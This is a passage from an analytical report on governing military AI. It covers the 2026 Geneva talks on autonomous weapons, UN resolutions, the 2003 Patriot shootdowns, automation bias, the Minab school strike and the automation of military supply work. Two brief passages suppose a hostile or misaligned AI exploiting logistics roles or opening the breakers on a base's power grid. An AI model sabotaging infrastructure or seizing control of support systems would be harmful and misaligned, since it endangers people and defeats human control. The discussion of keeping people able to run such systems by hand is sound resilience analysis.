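The main treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that it has 128 member states. Members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a formal expert group in 2017. Decisions require consensus, so a single government can block them.

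The expert group's work led to a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Magnus Løvold, a treaty supporter who followed the talks closely, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted to finish negotiating within a year.

The proposal became weaker as the week went on. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday, diplomats discussed a "framework protocol", though hardly anyone seemed to understand the term. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, they were considering whether to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". An hour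 and a half later, the states had dropped both and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The expert group will work on this text until 2028. It will recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A government that opposes binding rules can therefore object again when the group makes its recommendation.

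JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. The two countries may not have played equal parts, since Løvold describes both as weakening the text during the week but names only Russia as refusing the final wording. The American position still mattered, because a treaty without the United States would leave out one of the main developers of these weapons.

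None of the drafts that Løvold describes concerned supply, factories or bases. The convention could hardly cover them, since it exists to restrict weapons.

### The General Assembly

The United Nations General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block it, but its resolutions on military matters do not bind governments. In resolution 78/241 of December 2023, its first on autonomous weapons, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A year later it passed a second resolution, also about weapons, that called for consultations in New York.

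The Assembly went further in resolution 79/239 of December 2024, which asked for governments' views on the opportunities and risks of military AI, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. This is broad enough to include AI that runs a supply depot, so governments can raise the subject in their responses. But the resolution does not require a person to do any particular job.

Løvold argues that states that want binding rules will now have to look outside the convention. The Assembly could start treaty negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. No country with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty, so it binds none of them. A treaty on autonomous weapons could have the same problem, although it might still make other countries more reluctant to buy the weapons.

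### Why support functions are missing

The objections that started these debates are about killing. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 30 countries and 165 private organisations want a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. They worry about accidents, who would be accountable, and whether the weapons would comply with two rules in the law of war. One requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and the other forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Neither rule applies to an automated warehouse, because it does not attack anybody.

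The immediate prompt in Congress was the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and surveillance, and the Senate committee responded with rules on those two subjects and on nuclear weapons. Governments also tend to regard AI in logistics as a benefit, and nobody in these debates seems to have pressed the argument that a role in logistics would be useful to an AI hostile to people.

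When legislators want to keep people in support work, they treat it as a matter of jobs and readiness. A House Armed Services Committee list of amendments to the House defence bill includes a proposal by Representative Maggie Goodlander to prohibit hiring freezes and workforce reductions at public shipyards, where the Navy repairs its ships. This would do more to keep people in a support function than any of the bills on autonomous weapons. But it would protect only the size of the workforce, so a shipyard could give its welding to robots and still comply if it moved the welders to other work.

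## Do armed forces have their own reasons to keep people in control?

Commanders have their own reasons to keep control of weapons, because a weapon that attacks the wrong target may kill their troops. Those reasons had some effect after American Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. They are weaker when the victims are foreign civilians or when an enemy jams radio links. In supply and other support work, military interests mostly favour automation, because it keeps soldiers off dangerous roads and saves money. The best military reason to keep people in that work is that they may have to run things by hand after a cyberattack.

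### Why commanders want control

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, trusts the military to want weapons that work. Suppose a commander sends twenty drones to destroy the guns guarding a bridge, and they attack a farm instead. The guns are still there, the enemy is alert and the drones are gone. The commander loses more from this failure than any campaigner or judge would, and so has more reason to insist on testing beforehand. Soldiers may also refuse to use a weapon they distrust.

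The directive is evidence for this argument, since no statute or treaty required the Pentagon to write it in 2012. Scharre also thinks professional soldiers value control, but in his 2016 work for CNAS he worried about what happens when control fails. A soldier who misidentifies a target may make one mistake, while a faulty autonomous weapon can repeat the mistake until it runs out of ammunition, and so may every other weapon with the same software.

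Even if armed forces want a reliable weapon, someone has to find its faults before troops depend on it and decide that the faults are worth fixing.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the aircraft seemed to be heading for the battery. The Tornado's electronic identification signal was not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

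A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, covering types from around the world instead of the threat Iraq posed. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms. Much of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not easily check with anyone else. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

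On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Scharre's later account, officers ordered the battery to ready its launchers but did not intend it to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and published a summary in 2005. It found that the system operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so nearly everything in the sky was friendly. The board recommended involving operators more and changing the software, displays and training.

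This is a fairly good example of an armed force correcting itself. The mistakes killed allied and American airmen and damaged trust within the force. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft, an incident commanders could hardly ignore.

But three people died before the correction. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the Patriot for decades, wrote that tests had revealed its tendency to misclassify aircraft long before the war. The Army was concentrating on missile defence and did not fix the problem. In 2017 he still doubted that the Army had done enough about training. The Army also faced outside pressure in this case, because Britain had lost two airmen and held its own inquiry.

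### Does the person exercise judgment?

In the Tornado case a person decided to fire, but relied mainly on the computer's report. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, even when other evidence contradicts it. Because of this bias, a commander may keep a person in the procedure and sincerely but wrongly believe that the weapon is under control.

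Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this tendency in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice. The advice came from either a human or an AI, which the researchers described as highly competent or less competent.

Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were more likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task, participants' general trust in AI and the description of the adviser's competence.

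A short course on AI might therefore make soldiers more likely to trust it too much than no course would. But Horowitz and Kahn could not randomly assign people a background in AI, so those who knew more about it may have differed in other ways. The participants were also members of the public, with no lives at stake. The experiment is a reason to test real crews, but it cannot show how often a trained Patriot crew would accept a false alarm.

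In 2024 Kahn and two colleagues compared the Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, which does a similar job on ships. They argued that the services' different approaches to automation and training affected how crews used the two systems. Their argument supports the defenders of self-regulation, since a service can reduce automation bias through its own training.

Aegis crews have made terrible mistakes too. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Trusting the system more might have saved the people on board.

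Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, made a similar mistake in Afghanistan in 2009. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls that radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. Ramos gave permission to fire, the platoon hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have noticed contradictions in the reports, but would still leave lethal decisions in close ground combat to people. Ramos argues that a machine may cope in open ocean or at high altitude, but not in a street where a crouching child might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb.

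The story is stronger evidence for giving commanders better information than for Ramos's claim that AI can never replace their judgment. It does show one advantage of having a person decide, which is that somebody is responsible. Ramos told the commander at once who had made the decision.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian deaths in war, counted at least 157 people killed, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Early reports put the total at about 175. Munitions experts identified fragments of a Tomahawk missile. The United States was the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks.

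Satellite images show that by 2016 a wall separated the school from the Revolutionary Guard base it had once been part of. Reuters found that the school had a website with photographs of its pupils and was listed in a local business directory.

The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The government had not formally accepted responsibility by June, according to Airwars. President Trump blamed Iran, while Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told Congress in May that the incident "correlated" with an American strike.

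The main error seems to have been an old record that nobody corrected. According to press reports about the inquiry, summarised in a July letter from 25 senators published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), an analyst noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but entered the remark in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. Analysts looked at the site several more times without updating that database. The targeting system also reportedly warned that the intelligence was old, and officials ignored the warnings for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) attributes a similar account to three sources who spoke to CNN.

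How far AI contributed is still in dispute. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven targeting system during the campaign. But *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes former officials and others who blamed human analysts. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this compound was probably on a list that Central Command had compiled over decades. Officials who spoke to The New York Times also thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

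A later account gives AI a larger role. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) relays a September Bloomberg report that cited sources who knew the full inquiry's findings. The sources described outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

Both accounts could be true, since people could have created the false record and a fast AI-assisted process could then have left too little time to catch it. The September account deserves somewhat more weight because its sources knew what the inquiry had found, but they were anonymous and the inquiry was still secret. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reported in October, citing Bloomberg, that the Pentagon would not publish the inquiry's report until after 3 November at the earliest.

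More automation might have prevented the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a proposal for software to check targets against data from public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancies to a person. But the targeting system had reportedly displayed a warning that its information was old, so another warning would have helped only if officials had stopped to read it.

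The strike suggests that having people in the procedure is not enough. A Tomahawk flies to a target that people have chosen, so it is not an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. Albergotti writes that military lawyers could scrutinize the target lists, and that people carried out a further review in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

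Minab also suggests that the incentive to avoid mistakes depends on who suffers from them. The Patriot killed allied airmen, and Britain published its findings about 14 months later. The families in Minab are citizens of an enemy state and have far less influence on the Pentagon. Amnesty International USA says that Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's programmes for reducing civilian harm the year before. American commanders had no wish to hit a school and gained nothing by it, but if the reports are right, officials cared more about keeping to the schedule than about checking old targets.

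### Jamming, speed and fear of falling behind

Commanders can also have reasons to remove people. Most drones depend on a radio link to an operator, and CSIS points out that jamming, distance or hilly ground can cut it. A drone that can find its own target will keep working without that link. Losing a crewed aircraft can also lead to a large rescue operation. After Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, rescuing its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of people.

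A made-up example shows how jamming affects the choice between human operators and autonomy. Suppose 100 drones with human operators hit 60 targets when their links work and 10 when the enemy jams them. In autonomous mode, the same drones hit 40 targets whether or not they are jammed, but also hit five wrong ones. A commander who counts only enemy losses will choose autonomous mode if the chance of jamming is above 40 percent. One who thinks each wrong strike cancels out four good ones will choose it only above 80 percent.

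Both commanders want weapons that do what they intend, but they choose differently because one cares more about the mistakes than the other. Military self-interest alone cannot determine how much a commander should care. If the wrong targets were the commander's own trucks, self-interest would probably be enough to lead to the more cautious choice.

Armies also can't easily confirm that their rivals are keeping people involved, because a drone that waits for a person's approval may look exactly like one with that step switched off. An army that expects to face faster machines may take its own people out of the decision first. CSIS uses Russia's progress to argue that the United States should start experimenting now, but its paper is inconsistent about how far Russia has got. One passage says nobody has fielded full autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest, while another says Russia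 is already fielding fully autonomous systems. If analysts who study the subject are unsure, generals could easily overestimate a rival.

The usual argument that armed forces have their own reasons to keep people in control is that unreliable autonomy loses battles. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, interviewed a Ukrainian drone developer who thought the Minab strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. In a version of the story in Air Force Times, the developer said that automatic targeting captured less than half of targets because the rest were camouflaged. Ukrainian drone companies therefore leave the final decision to a person. Ukraine faces heavy jamming and a shortage of soldiers, so it would have strong reasons to remove people if the machines were good enough.

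This is probably the best evidence that self-interest can restrain an army in wartime. But the restraint depends on the software performing worse than people. Air Force Times also cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in bad conditions, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures are old for AI. Once software recognises camouflaged vehicles better than tired soldiers do, armies will have the same self-interested reason to let it decide.

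### Why the same motives favour automated supply

In support functions, a commander who wants to protect soldiers will often want fewer of them doing the work. Supply convoys are the clearest example. The Army Environmental Policy Institute calculated in 2009 that attacks on fuel and water convoys in Iraq and Afghanistan had killed or wounded more than 3,000 Army personnel and contractors between 2003 and 2007. In fiscal 2007, roughly 6,000 fuel convoys had about 170 casualties, or about one for every 24 convoys in Afghanistan and one for every 39 in Iraq.

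If driverless trucks had halved the number of people on those convoys and everything else had stayed the same, about 85 fewer people would have been killed or wounded. Anyone defending a rule that kept a driver in every truck would have to justify those losses. The Army has tested a compromise called "leader-follower", in which several uncrewed trucks follow one with a driver. The driver is there because the uncrewed trucks need a guide, so better navigation would remove that reason for keeping a person in the convoy.

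Armed forces also have less fear of losing control of autonomous systems in supply work. A truck that takes the wrong road may delay a delivery, but that is less serious than firing a missile at an ally, and the commander can often send another truck. Where the work involves explosives, as at a plant that fills shells, safety is another reason to keep people away from it.

Labour is another consideration. The Army fell about 15,000 recruits short of its target in fiscal 2022. It met a lower target two years later, but a commander with too few soldiers will still prefer to use them for fighting. Staffing a job around the clock is also expensive. A single seat in a base's control room needs 168 hours of cover a week, or about five full-time workers after allowing for leave and training. If each worker cost $100,000 a year, the seat would cost $500,000 a year, and a large base might have many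 such seats.

Competition adds to the pressure to automate. An army that can move ammunition with half as many drivers can send the rest to the front or support a larger force, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. The software only has to be cheaper or safer than the people it replaces, so armies can have reason to adopt it even if it is imperfect.

### Running things by hand

The risk that an enemy will attack the software gives armed forces a strong reason of their own to keep people in support work. DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026) reported in December on a breach of an Air Force system that brings together applications for command, logistics and personnel data. A successful attack on such a system could disrupt many kinds of work at once. A warehouse whose staff can still find and issue parts using paper records is less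 vulnerable.

The best-documented case of people taking over by hand comes from a civilian power grid. On 23 December 2015, hackers got into the computers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and remotely opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The companies sent workers to the substations to close the breakers manually, and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the companies still had people who knew how to use them. Restoring power might have taken longer on a more automated grid with fewer staff.

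This motive is close to the one behind a human-operation mandate. A base commander who fears hackers is planning for a day when someone else has taken over the control software. The base would need workers who could restore power without the computers whether a foreign intelligence service or a misaligned AI had opened the breakers at a substation.

The US Navy has acted on a similar worry. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching students to navigate by the stars once satellite navigation seemed to make the skill unnecessary. It brought the lessons back in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack the satellite system. No outside law required this, so armed forces can recognise the value of a manual skill and choose to preserve it.

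But the lessons took only a few hours, and the ships kept using satellites. Resilience gives a commander a reason to keep a skill for emergencies, which takes much less work than having people do the job every day. The skill may also fade if nobody uses it. An electrician who last closed a breaker by hand in a training exercise three years ago might struggle to do it at night during an attack.

A commander can also make a base more resilient without keeping many people. To protect its power supply, a base might install spare generators, a second control system from another company, or automatic switches that hackers cannot reach, all sensible defences against an ordinary cyberattack. To match what the Ukrainian distributors did, it would need enough trained electricians to reach every substation and would have to pay them even in years when nothing went wrong, so most commanders would probably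 buy the equipment instead.
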